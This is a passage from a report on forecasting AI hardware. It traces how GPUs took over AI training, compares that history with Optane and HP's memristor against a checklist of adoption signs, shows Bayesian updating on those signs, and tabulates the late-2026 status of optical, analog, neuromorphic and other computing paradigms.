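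Papers on a technology can become scarcer as it approaches the market, because companies stop publishing what they want to sell. ETO's *The state of global chip research* counts about 475,000 papers from 2018 to 2023 but notes that this excludes patents and research that companies keep private. Khan, Ahn and colleagues, in *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape*, call publication and patent data backward-looking by definition. They propose tracking what leading chip companies publish and how it relates to their patents. This would probably be a better indicator than the total number of papers, since a company with its own factories pays for research it expects to use.

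### How GPUs took over AI

GPUs began as chips for drawing video games. Programmers who wanted to use them for anything else had to write their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its GPUs.

In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford trained neural networks up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on a dual-core CPU. One network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the CPU program is written. In 2010 Intel engineers tuned 14 common calculations for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sold CPUs, so it had an interest in that result, and the 14 calculations did not include training a neural network.

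Software and independent tests came next. Theano, a free program from the University of Montreal, let researchers describe a network once and run it on either kind of chip. In 2011 a Swiss group used networks trained on GPUs to win a traffic-sign recognition contest, and its system made fewer mistakes than the human testers. The decisive result came in 2012 in ImageNet, a yearly photo-labelling contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Nvidia counted 4 ImageNet entries that used GPUs in 2012, 60 in 2013 and 110 in 2014.

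Large buyers took longer to adopt GPUs. In 2012 a team from Google and Stanford used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later a Stanford group trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs. Google then bought about 40,000 GPUs for $130 million, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). Nvidia's data-centre revenue did not rise sharply until its 2017 financial year, when it reached $830 million, up from $339 million the year before. The first convincing measurement of training on GPUs came about seven years before this boom in sales.

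GPUs can't serve as a test of the half of the list about factories, because gamers were already buying them by the million. They also succeeded without a second supplier of compatible chips, since PyTorch did not officially offer a version for AMD's GPUs until 2021.

### The same list applied to two failures

| Sign | GPUs for AI | Optane | HP's memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system measurement | 2009 | 2019, but slower than DRAM | None |
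| Process design kit | Ordinary CMOS | None for outsiders | None |
| Independent benchmark | Won ImageNet in 2012 | Drives did well in reviews from 2017 | None |
| Built-in software support | From 2010 | Linux and some databases | None |
| Repeat purchases | By the mid-2010s | Too few to fill the factory | None |
| Second supplier | Years later | None, and Micron left in 2021 | None |
| Wafer volume | Large, from games | One half-empty factory | None |

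Anyone using this list would have had reason to doubt the memristor from the start. HP published impressive results for single devices and announced a series of launch dates, but The Machine, the computer it had planned to build with memristors, ran on DRAM.

Optane is the harder case because it had products, good reviews and software support. A forecaster who simply counted favorable signs in 2019 would have been too optimistic. The warning signs were the lack of large orders and, later, the loss of Optane's only factory about 16 months before Intel gave up on it.

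Each sign has to concern the use being forecast. Resistive memory, the technology behind HP's memristor, later gained factory support and several suppliers, but as storage inside microcontrollers. That would have been misleading evidence that it could replace DRAM and hard disks, which was HP's goal. These three cases are also too few to prove that the list works, and anyone drawing up such a list today already knows how they ended.

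### Updating a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a new sign should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a new processor a 5% chance of reaching inference use by a certain year. It then wins an independent benchmark, which the forecaster thinks happens to 60% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 such processors, 50 would succeed, and 30 of those would show the sign. Of the 950 failures, 95 would show it too. The chance of success given the sign is therefore

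30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

The forecast depends heavily on how many failures also show the sign. If 30% of failures show it instead of 10%, the forecast rises only from 5% to about 10%. A large funding round might occur in 95% of successes and 80% of failures, so seeing one would raise the forecast only from 5% to 6%.

The absence of an early sign can also be evidence. If the processor has had time to win a benchmark and hasn't, its chance of becoming competitive falls from 5% to about 2%. But if a technology is still ten years from a product, the lack of a benchmark win is almost no evidence against it.

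Related signs shouldn't count as separate evidence. If built-in software support, like the benchmark win, appeared in 60% of successes and 10% of failures, and the two signs were independent, it would raise the forecast from 24% to 65%. But a chip that wins on a large language model must already have good software. If built-in support then follows in 90% of successes and 60% of failures, the forecast rises only to 32%.

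### The signs in late 2026

Independent sources settle some of the entries below. For example, MLCommons' list of submitters shows the lack of benchmark submissions. Most entries marked "partly" rely on the developers' own measurements. Optical links need no support in PyTorch, and MLPerf doesn't test them separately.

| Paradigm | Whole-system measurement | Design kit | Benchmark win | Built-in software | Repeat purchases | Second supplier | Wafer volume |
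|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links | Partly | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optical processors | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Analog in-memory | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Neuromorphic | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermodynamic | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reversible | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Superconducting | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
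| Quantum | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Optical links already meet nearly every criterion that applies to them. Mereu reports that STMicroelectronics ships optical chips in volume from its factory in France, with Amazon's cloud business as lead customer, and that the company chose full-size 300-millimetre wafers from the start.

"Partly" means different things for different paradigms. Optical processors and analog chips have run small AI models, while the Loihi 2 figures for a language model are estimates from one part of the model. Factories offer design kits for optical links and for resistive memory as storage, but these don't cover everything a processor needs. The "yes" entries for neuromorphic, thermodynamic and reversible chips are almost uninformative, because these chips use ordinary CMOS, for which design kits already existed.

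For processors, the next sign to look for is a whole-system measurement on a large language model. Optical processors may be the first to be measured this way. Reuther and colleagues count Q.ANT as the first company to release a commercial optical accelerator, but they were still waiting for its peak speed and power figures in their 2025 survey. Q.ANT expects to match CMOS within a few years, according to its roadmap.
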